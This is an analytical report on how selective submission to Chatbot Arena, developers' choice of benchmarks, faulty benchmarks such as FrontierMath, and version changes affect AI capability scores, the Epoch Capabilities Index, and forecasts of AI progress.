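The best-documented dispute over selective submission concerns Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed two million of its head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and published a rating for only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

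Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain this way, but they describe the result inconsistently. In one passage, testing ten versions raises the best rating by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50.

They also tried it on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

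LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test several versions and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised to state explicitly in future that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

LMArena objected mainly that the simulated gain depended on how widely the researchers assumed the ratings would vary. It estimated that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would shrink toward zero as new votes came in. It also said that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

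The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes two reasons why the best of several versions gets a high rating. That version may have been lucky, an error that shrinks with more votes. Or voters may really prefer it, in which case the leaderboard has helped the developer find its best model.

The best-of-several calculation makes the two sides easier to reconcile. The identical copies had 95% margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. At that level, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points from luck alone. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions implies a standard error of about 5, which would take roughly five times as many votes as the copies had. Luck can therefore plausibly add 10 to 25 points, enough to move a model past several rivals.

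A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that really differ in how much voters like them. Most of that gain would be genuine if the company released the winning version, which Meta did not do with Llama 4 Maverick.

A model that really does better with voters may not have improved in general ability. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts similar to those on the site. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the training mix, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show what would happen with human voters. Even so, a company that collects more of the site's prompts has a better chance to tune its models to them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each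 received about a fifth of all the data.

The operators, now called Arena, later changed the rules. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that since September 18, 2025, a model first tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough new votes after its release. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions and see the results privately. If a model joins the leaderboard before its official release, the developer must confirm in writing that the leaderboard version and the released version are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

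These rules address luck and switched versions, but not tuning models to appeal to voters. They also protect only people who check the live leaderboard. If a database copied a preliminary rating without the tag and never updated it, any error from luck would remain.

### Which results developers publish

Selective publication can mislead even when every published score is accurate. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and reproduced the developer's score on GPQA Diamond. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them based on DeepSeek's results.

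The gap varied widely between benchmarks. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, one point behind Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model, or the model may have done better on public benchmarks because its training included similar or identical questions. CAISI's results do not show which explanation is right. In either case, someone who collected only DeepSeek's figures would have put the model about six months too far ahead, even though the figures were correct.

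CAISI found a similar contrast for GLM-5.2. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark that CAISI wrote.

CAISI is an American agency judging Chinese competitors, so some skepticism is reasonable. But its estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. This suggests that an index can avoid much of the bias in developers' own scores if it includes independent results, as the ECI does.

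Developers have a lot of freedom in what they publish. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (39%) appeared in only one release. The most common benchmark, the math competition AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of releases, and the tenth most common appeared in about 25%.

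With so little overlap, developers can easily select favorable results, but this doesn't prove that they hide bad ones. A company may choose an unusual benchmark because its model does an unusual job, and the collection includes models that generate images, audio and video. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards and research papers, where developers may report less flattering scores.

Publishing only a model's best results could inflate its ECI value. Suppose a model's results on ten benchmarks scatter randomly around its overall level, and the developer publishes only the best four, the minimum for an ECI value. Their average will be about 0.9 standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation were three ECI points, the model would look nearly three points better than it is. No one has measured how often developers select results this way, so this example only illustrates a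 possible bias.

Developers also decide how to report their rivals' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In eight of them, the developers reran all the rival models under one setup, while in 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. An aggregator that takes a rival's score from such a report may be using a copied score, and it could credit the test to the wrong organization. Only eight of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

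Outside checks are least common for the kinds of benchmark where they would be most useful. Reuel and colleagues found that the developer was the only source of scores in 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones, but only 0.8% for safety ones. Scores on agent benchmarks depend heavily on the scaffold, and developers rarely disclose enough of their setup for others to adjust for it. Epoch AI's reassuring result for GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence about agent benchmarks, where developers make far more choices and there are fewer independent scores to compare with theirs.

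## What happens to the data when a benchmark is found faulty or is replaced?

When a benchmark is found faulty, its maintainers may correct it, or its users may move to another one. Either way, the old scores stay in circulation but are not comparable with the new ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems in FrontierMath. Scores rose across the board, although no model had improved. A database that keeps the old and new scores under one name will show that rise as progress.

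### How FrontierMath's error rate went from 5% to 42%

In an early description of FrontierMath, Epoch AI said that expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

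Both figures were far too low. A May 11, 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch released version 2 on June 12, and the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the number of problems corrected and removed.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
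|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Unchanged | 172 | 31 | 203 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Chance can hardly explain the difference between the early subsample and the 2026 audit. If 42% of the problems had errors, a random sample of just 20 would have contained about eight faulty problems. The early reviewers more likely missed errors, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days. The 2026 audit may also have counted smaller defects.

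A wrong answer key lowers a model's score when the model solves the problem correctly. The website Tech Jack Solutions reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on Tier 4 before the correction, but said it was unclear whether Epoch or OpenAI had run the tests. If errors had made a third of the Tier 1–3 problems impossible to get right, the model would have solved 78% of the rest. This illustrative figure may differ from the model's score on version 2, because a model can sometimes match the key on a flawed problem, and some corrected problems may have become harder or easier.

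The order of the models stayed broadly similar after the correction, but the distances between them may have changed. With a third of the problems impossible, models that could solve 78% and 66% of the sound problems would score 52% and 44%. Correcting the test would widen the first model's lead from 8 points to 12. Someone who only wants to know which model is best loses little by using the old scores, but someone measuring the speed of progress would underestimate it by a third.

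The errors also affected Epoch's estimate of how much of the benchmark was beyond the models of the time. Models had solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch judged that less than 70% were within reach. Setting aside another 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for those models. But the audit found errors in 42%, nearly as many as the 43% that no model had solved. Models probably solved some of the flawed problems, but many of the problems that looked too hard may simply have had wrong answers. A forecaster who assumed that scores on version 1 could reach 100% would have set the ceiling too high.

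### Two tests in one column

Suppose a model released in March scores 45% on the old version of a benchmark and would score 60% on the corrected one, but nobody reruns it. A slightly better model comes out in July and scores 63% on the corrected version. A database with one column for the benchmark would show a gain of 18 points in four months, when the real gain is three. Both scores are correct and match their sources, so a check for copying errors would not catch the problem. The database misattributes the scores by listing results from two versions under one name.

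People could easily make this error with FrontierMath's data. Epoch keeps version 1 on a separate page, so careful users of its site can tell the versions apart. But *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays an announcement that Epoch had added version 2 scores for only "a selection of notable models", and anyone who wants a long series will be tempted to fill the gaps with old scores. Copies of the data elsewhere may also lack the version label. An earlier update to FrontierMath is one possible reason OpenAI and Epoch reported different scores for o3.

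Rerunning every model is the cleanest solution, but it can be expensive, and some old models are no longer available. A cheaper solution is to compare models only on the 203 problems that did not change. Epoch could calculate those scores from its stored answers, and it could also regrade old answers where only the answer key was wrong. People who have only the published percentages can do neither. If the wording of a problem changed, the model has to answer it again, because its old answer was to a different question.

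### How many other benchmarks are faulty?

Like FrontierMath, two coding benchmarks have also had problems. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a checked version of an earlier benchmark and retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the other benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, based on a review by supervised AI agents and a separate check by human annotators.

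Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful to a forecaster because it would show how much of a model's result depends on the faulty tasks.

Epoch AI now also audits other people's benchmarks. It launched Benchmark Reviews in the fall of 2026 to provide "a consistent source of information on benchmark quality", according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch grades a benchmark Verified or Flawed, or finds that it has too little information for a verdict. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a batch of eight announced on October 23, one benchmark was Verified, three were Flawed and four lacked enough information. The batch is too small to give an error rate for benchmarks in general, and Epoch may not have chosen the benchmarks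 at random.

It takes less work to find faulty questions by looking at which models get them right. On a sound question, models with high total scores should usually do better than models with low ones. If the strongest models tend to miss a question that weak ones get right, the answer key may be wrong. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab collected many models' answers from HELM and used three statistics that measure departures from the expected pattern to rank the questions by how suspicious they looked. Experts then checked the top 50 on each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid.

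The experts looked only at the most suspicious questions, so 84% is not the share of all questions that are faulty. The method also misses errors. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, people had already marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and none of the three statistics found all 88.

Correcting GSM8K changed the ranking much more than correcting FrontierMath did, moving DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place. A likely reason is that GSM8K is nearly saturated. When most models get almost every sound question right, their order depends mainly on the faulty ones. On a harder test, models differ enough in ability that faulty questions affect the order less.

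Some faults are in the grading rather than the questions. When the researchers examined the first 100 GSM8K questions as HELM had scored them, they judged about 30 to be invalid. About 28 of those were grading problems, such as rejecting "$4.00" because the answer key listed "4". A different testing program might grade the same answers correctly. Two aggregators can therefore use identical questions and have very different error rates, and fixing the grader changes the scores without creating a new benchmark version.

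### Linking old scores to new ones

If some models have taken both versions of a test, a forecaster can use them to convert old scores to the new scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried this on two pairs of tests by fitting a straight line:

new score = α + β × old score + error

The intercept α measures how much easier or harder one version is by a constant amount for every model. The slope β measures how large a given improvement looks on the new version relative to the old one, so it looks equally large on both if β is 1 and larger on the new one if β is above 1.

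Costa's first pair is two versions of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Horizons grow roughly exponentially, so Costa used base-2 logarithms, which count each doubling as one step. Seven models had horizons on both version 1.0 and version 1.1. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390.

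With that slope, if one model's horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is about 2.3 times the other's on the new version (2^1.206). If horizons doubled every seven months on version 1.0, the same models would show a doubling every 5.8 months on version 1.1, or every 5.0 to 6.9 months given the interval. If someone used version 1.0 for older models and version 1.1 for newer ones, progress would seem to speed up at the switch even if it had been steady. A nonzero α would also add a jump or drop there.

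The slope alone does not show which version is better. Version 1.1 may measure long tasks more accurately, in which case the older trend was too slow. Fitting the whole line on one version is safest, and it is often possible because Costa's data include METR horizons for 26 models. Only models with no score on the newer version need a conversion.

Costa's second pair is MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with scores for six models. Here the slope depends on the scale used for the scores. On raw percentages it was 1.312, so a one-point gain on MMLU corresponded to about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. On log-odds it was 0.976, close to the slope of 1 that a pure shift would give. (The log-odds of a score p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so they keep growing as p approaches 100%.) The probit, a similar scale, gave 1.043, and plain logarithms gave 1.984.

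These results are compatible because the same difference in log-odds produces a smaller difference in percentage points near the top of a test. Suppose MMLU-Pro is harder than MMLU by one unit of log-odds for every model. A model with 80% on MMLU would then get about 60% on MMLU-Pro, and one with 90% would get about 77%. The gap grows from 10 points to 17 even though the log-odds slope is 1. A forecaster who converts scores therefore has to choose a scale, and the choice can change the apparent speed of progress.

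Costa notes that log-odds are a natural choice for scores with a maximum, but not the only defensible one. MMLU-Pro also has different questions from MMLU, gives more answer options and requires more reasoning. The line describes how six models did on both tests, but it doesn't establish that the tests measure the same ability. A new model that is unusually good at reasoning might do much better on MMLU-Pro than the line would predict from its MMLU score.

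### Why six or seven models are too few

With so few models, Costa's method can reliably detect only large stretches. By the usual standard, an analysis should find a real effect at least 80% of the time. The METR comparison and the MMLU comparison on log-odds meet that standard only if the true slope differs from 1 by about 0.25 or more. Costa calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 would take about 31 shared models for METR and 23 for MMLU.

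The margin has to shrink by a factor of about 2.5. Random error falls with the square root of the number of models, so that alone would require about six times as many models, or roughly 44 for METR. The requirement drops to 31 because a larger sample also gives a better estimate of the noise. With only seven models, that estimate is uncertain, so the analysis must use wider intervals, but this extra width mostly disappears by 30 models.

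Those numbers assume that the additional models would be as noisy and as spread out as the original ones. Doubling the spread of scores reduces the error in the slope as much as quadrupling the number of models, so a dozen models ranging from very weak to very strong could give a more precise slope than 30 models of similar strength.

The MMLU slope of 0.976 is therefore weak evidence that the relationship is a pure shift. Its 95% interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, which includes stretches large enough to matter to a forecast. The evidence for a stretch in METR's measure is better, because the interval excludes 1 and the slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one model is left out. But a small sample tends to produce a statistically significant result only when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the true slope may be closer to 1 than the estimate of 1.206 is.

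### When an index changes its contents

Composite indices face the same difficulty each time they add or drop a benchmark. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that raising scores is now better understood than creating meaningful tests for the strongest models. As models max out the old tests, index operators have to keep finding new ones. The Artificial Analysis index had reached version 5 by October 2026.

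In an index that simply averages its benchmarks, replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's score. Suppose a model scores 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on four tests, for an average of 75%. If a test on which it scores 30% replaces the first, its average falls to 60%. A better model released later might average 66% and look worse than the old model did. If the operator recalculates every model's score on the new set of tests, the series stays consistent, but models that never took the new tests drop out. A forecaster who saved values from Artificial Analysis before version 5 should not plot them on the same line as later ones unless the older models have new values too.

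The ECI avoids the worst of this because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. It can treat a corrected benchmark as a new one with its own difficulty, if the database keeps the two versions separate. However, every value can change when new data arrive. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gave GPT-6 Astra a value of 166 on September 16, 2026. By October 23, according to Mantell and Stewart, that value had risen to 169, and Claude Fable 5.1's had risen by two points. Additional test results, new benchmarks or revised difficulty estimates could each have caused these changes.

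Three points is about 11 weeks of progress on the reasoning line. The change also makes Epoch's forecast harder to check, because Astra's first value fit the trend but its October value is two to four points above it. Comparing the October value with the September line could be misleading, because the same update may have raised the older models' scores and the line with them. A fair test would use the same edition of the index for both the forecast and the outcome, which is possible only if someone has saved a dated copy of the data.

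## How far can these errors move a capability trend or a forecast date?

Scattered copying errors would probably move an ECI forecast by days or weeks, because each model's value draws on several benchmarks. Errors that all push scores in the same direction and grow each year could move it by months. Choices that aren't errors, such as which year the trend starts, can move it by more than a year.

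### How the ECI turns scores into a trend

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They assume that one number can describe a model's capability and that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0% and 100%. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how steeply the score rises with capability, and it is larger when the benchmark's tasks are closer to each other in difficulty.

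The team took its data from Epoch AI's database and excluded models with three or fewer scores, which left 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then fitted C, D and α by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and recorded scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The fit counts every recorded score equally, so it treats a typing mistake the same way as a surprising result.

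Only the difference between a model's capability (C) and a benchmark's difficulty (D) affects the predictions, so the team had to fix the scale. It gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public ECI rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one unit on the paper's scale is about 24 ECI points.

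Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year. Extending that trend gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. They converted this into a METR time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30), meaning tasks that take a person that long. The conversion magnifies errors because the horizon grows exponentially with capability. If the capability estimate is 0.1 units too high, the predicted horizon is about 45% too long.

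Epoch AI has since updated the trend with data from September 1, 2026. Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8), followed by GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7, Claude Opus 5 with 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 161.1. The intervals overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain. The trend line for reasoning models, which rises by 14.2 points a year, was at about 165 that day, nearly three points above the best model. The line was higher because no model had set a record since June. GPT-6 Astra has since closed that gap.

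### What one wrong score does

Suppose a model scores near 50% on four benchmarks that all have a slope of 1. At that point on the curve, one more unit of capability raises a score by 25 percentage points. If one score is 10 points too high, that benchmark alone would overstate the model's capability by 0.4 units. The other three scores are right, so the error in C is about a quarter of that, or 0.1 units.

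| Benchmarks the model took | Error in C | Error in ECI points | Equivalent progress at 0.55 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, the minimum | 0.10 | 2.4 | About two months |
| 7, about the average in Ho's data | 0.06 | 1.4 | About five weeks |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 13 days |

*Each row assumes a single score that is 10 points too high, and treats the benchmarks' difficulties as fixed.*

By the same reasoning, one wrong score should hardly affect Anthropic's version of the index, which uses hundreds of benchmarks.

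The error matters less on a steeper benchmark and more on a nearly saturated one. If a model scores 95% on all four of its benchmarks, recording one score as 92% lowers C by about 0.15 units. This three-point error changes C more than the 10-point error did near 50%, because the curve is much flatter at 95%. The problem mainly affects models whose only scores are on old, easy tests. If the other three scores are near 50%, they largely determine C, and an error on the saturated benchmark has little effect.

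Duplicate records also change the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight. The same would happen if a database stored one benchmark under two names, which is a common failure when software matches names. A mistake copied into both entries would count twice.

Most of the models in Epoch AI's table with data up to December 2025 also appear in its September 2026 table. Among the 19 highest-scoring models in the older table, GPT-5's score is fixed at 150, and the other 18 scores moved by an average of 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress. New test results and new benchmarks account for some of that movement, so the effect of correcting mistakes was probably smaller.

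### From one model to the trend line

Random errors mostly make the trend less certain, without making it consistently steeper or flatter. Suppose each of the 13 models on Epoch's reasoning line has seven scores, and 5% of the scores are wrong by 10 points, half of them too high and half too low. A model's ECI value would typically be off by about 0.8 points. These errors would add 0.4 points of uncertainty to the slope of 14.2 points a year and 0.6 points to the forecast for January 1, 2027, which is about two weeks of progress. Epoch's 90% interval for that date runs from 166 to 176 and already covers some of this uncertainty, because random errors make the models scatter more widely around the line.

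An error in a model's score shifts a forecast most when the model is at the end of the trend line. If the score for Claude Fable 5, the latest model on the line, were 2.4 points too high, the slope would be about 0.5 points a year too steep and the January forecast 0.9 points too high. The line would reach 170 about three weeks early. The same error for GPT-5 Pro, near the middle of the line, would move that date by only about a week.

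GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet define the ECI scale. If GPT-5's capability were estimated 0.1 units too high, the 20 points between the two models would cover 0.94 units instead of 0.84, and every slope in ECI points would come out about 11% too low. Epoch's table gives no interval for either model because their ECI scores are fixed by definition.

The trend line includes only record-setting models, so overrated models are more likely to appear on it than underrated ones. The database has a similar bias because Ho and colleagues keep only the highest score when a model has several on one benchmark from different settings. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the ECI does this across levels of reasoning effort and hosting providers. The rule makes sense for measuring a model's best performance, and it discards low scores from faulty hosts. But if someone enters a score that is too high, the rule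 keeps it and discards the correct ones.

A database, like a developer, can produce the best-of-several effect from valid scores if it keeps only a model's highest score on each benchmark. If a model has three scores on each benchmark that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of three points, the highest will be 2.5 points too high on average. That raises C by 0.1 units near the middle of the curve. Adding more benchmarks does not reduce this bias, because the scores on all of them are too high.

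An upward error in a model's score can flatten the trend line. Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, 2026, scored 0.9 points less than Claude Fable 5, so it did not set a record and is not included in the trend. If its score were one point higher, it would be included as a new record, but it would still be about a point below the trend for that date. Adding it would lower the slope from 14.2 to just under 14 points a year.

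Errors that grow over time are the most damaging. Overstating every score by the same amount leaves the slope of the trend unchanged, but an overstatement that grew from zero to 0.1 units over two years would add 0.05 units a year, which is 9% of a measured slope of 0.55. A forecaster using that slope would expect a gain of 1.65 units over today's recorded level to take three years, when it would really take three and a half. About two months of the delay would come from the overstated starting point and the rest from the overstated slope.

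Such a drift could arise if developers' scores became more flattering, if testers tried more settings on newer models, or if a database switched partway through to an easier version of a benchmark. Ho and colleagues looked for one sign of this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and random splits often gave gaps nearly as large. Ho and colleagues call 0.12 units a sixth of a year's progress, though at 0.55 units a year it is more than a fifth. If the whole gap had developed within two years, it would have added 11% to the slope.

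### Choices that matter more than the errors

The trend is fairly stable when the set of benchmarks changes. Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times and got a median slope of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the slopes between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that fixes the scale or the minimum number of scores per model made little difference. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve.

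The starting date had a larger effect. The main analysis begins in 2023, when the data become plentiful. Including earlier models lowered the slope to 0.42 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.46. The capability forecast for late 2028 fell from about 4.5 to 3.8, a difference equal to 15 months of progress at the faster rate. The errors in the examples above all had much smaller effects.

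The choice of curve can matter even more. METR fitted an exponential curve to its time horizons, which doubled about every seven months, and predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, was June 6, 2025. By the paper's measure, the S-curve fits better, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

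That comparison favors the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so the few models with long horizons dominate the result, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were rather than make their own.

Later results weigh against a plateau. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's horizons were 91 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 that August, so the ceiling would have to be a little over 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 289 minutes, although its interval ran from 109 to 1,225. The ECI frontier has also kept rising, from 150 for GPT-5 to 169 for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. Still, one team forecast month-long tasks while another, using the same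 records, forecast a ceiling of a few hours, and checking those records could not have settled which was right.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI tested for a change of pace by fitting two connected lines to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the bend at April 8, 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

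One of the 17 records appears to be misdated. The older table lists a single "Gemini 1.5 Pro", dated May 24, 2024, with a value of 132.3. The September 2026 table lists two versions, one from May 2024 with 127.2 and one from September 2024 with 132.7. The older table therefore seems to have given the May release date to the September model's score. With the right date, that model would not have set a record, because OpenAI's o1-mini, released 12 days earlier, had a higher score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken its place among the 17.

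Refitting the two lines with that one change moves the bend to about early May 2024 and raises the speed-up from 1.85 to about 2.0. The same calculation on the original 17 points reproduces Epoch's slopes. So a five-point error on a model right next to the bend shifted the date by a few weeks and slightly understated the acceleration. Mistral 7B's date also differs between the tables, by eight months, but that has no effect because the model was never on the frontier.

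A mistake in the analysis mattered even less. Epoch joined the two lines in a way that did not give the best overall fit. Correcting this changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year and moved the bend by one day.

Errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole acceleration. The second line is steeper by 7.1 points a year and covers about 1.6 years, so inflation would have to grow by more than 11 points, or nearly half a unit. On benchmarks where models score near 50%, all scores would have to be about 12 percentage points too high. The developers' GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch checked were, on average, less than one percentage point higher than its own. If inflation grew by 0.1 units, the speed-up would fall from 1.85 to about 1.7 times.

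Chance is a more serious alternative explanation for an apparent acceleration. Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, they found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just under the two-fold threshold they had set for a detection. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and then looking for other evidence.

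Epoch AI did so in April 2026 with four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted what came next, mainly over the following six months. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of math benchmarks, the best fit had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The overall conclusion held for all four ways of choosing the data points. A jump when reasoning models arrived in September 2024 may also explain why the earlier analysis put the bend in April, since connected lines can approximate a jump only by getting steeper before it.

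The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Its data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. WeirdML also gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained for those conditions. The other three measures concentrate on math and programming, where a computer can easily check answers, so progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

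Copying errors probably don't explain why the three measures agree. METR runs its own tests, and Epoch built the math index from question-by-question results instead of published percentages. The measures are not fully independent, though, because the math index and the ECI share some math benchmarks.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained model. A common way to measure how far these trail closed models is to find the first closed model with at least the same score and count the months between the two releases. Epoch's September 2026 values give these lags:

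| Open-weight model | Release date | ECI | First closed model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5, 2026) | 4.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | August 13, 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 5, 2026) | 6.2 months |

The first lag is close to CAISI's separate estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. But lags measured this way are very sensitive to small errors, because closed models set records only every month or two. DeepSeek's August version scored 0.11 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released on December 11, 2025. If DeepSeek's version had scored 0.11 points less, its lag would have been 8 months instead of 6.2.

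If a larger error made Kimi K3's value 2.4 points too high, as in the example with four benchmarks, its true lag would be 7.1 months. If the value were 2.4 points too low, the lag would be 2.8 months. The published 90% interval for the value, from 154.7 to 159.7, allows about the same range of lags.

Comparing an open model with the trend line instead of a single rival removes the sudden jumps. Measured this way, Kimi K3 was 5.1 months behind and DeepSeek's August version was 7.9 months behind. An error of 2.4 points would still change either figure by two months. Averages over many models, such as Epoch's estimate that Chinese models have lagged by seven months since 2023, are less sensitive to random errors. They could still be too high if hosting problems lower open models' scores more often than closed models' scores.

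### Comparing the trend with other data

A forecaster might want to check a trend in scores against training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Costa tried this in August 2026 and found too few models with both kinds of data. Of the 62 models in the audit, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both. Nineteen of the 27 closed models, including every one released in 2026, had no compute estimate. None of the 35 open-weight models had a time horizon.

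Costa chose the 62 models for that analysis and describes them as an audit sample, not a census, so the seven with both kinds of data are not the only ones. Epoch's table from its 2024 acceleration analysis lists 15, including eight open-weight models released since 2024. Costa used only version 1.1 of METR's measure, which may explain the difference. Fifteen models are still few for a forecast, and some of the compute figures are rough. For example, Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4's compute spans a factor of five.

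The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time horizon program. Costa calculates that this concentration is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. A bias in METR's tasks or methods could affect all 52 results, so they should not count as 52 independent confirmations. The percentage depends on which results Costa collected, and it does not describe the ECI, which draws on dozens of benchmarks.

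The ECI agrees well with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest. The R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was 0.85. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, which suggests that combining benchmarks cancels out some of the noise in each. Part of the agreement is unsurprising, since almost any two measures of AI ability will rise together over several years.

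Gringras and Salahshoor found similar agreement between the ECI and Chatbot Arena's ratings, with a correlation of 0.93 across the 53 models that have both. The Arena ratings come from visitors' votes, so mistakes in copying benchmark scores cannot have produced the match. But a correlation across weak and strong models can be high even if the two measures often disagree about which of the leading models is best.

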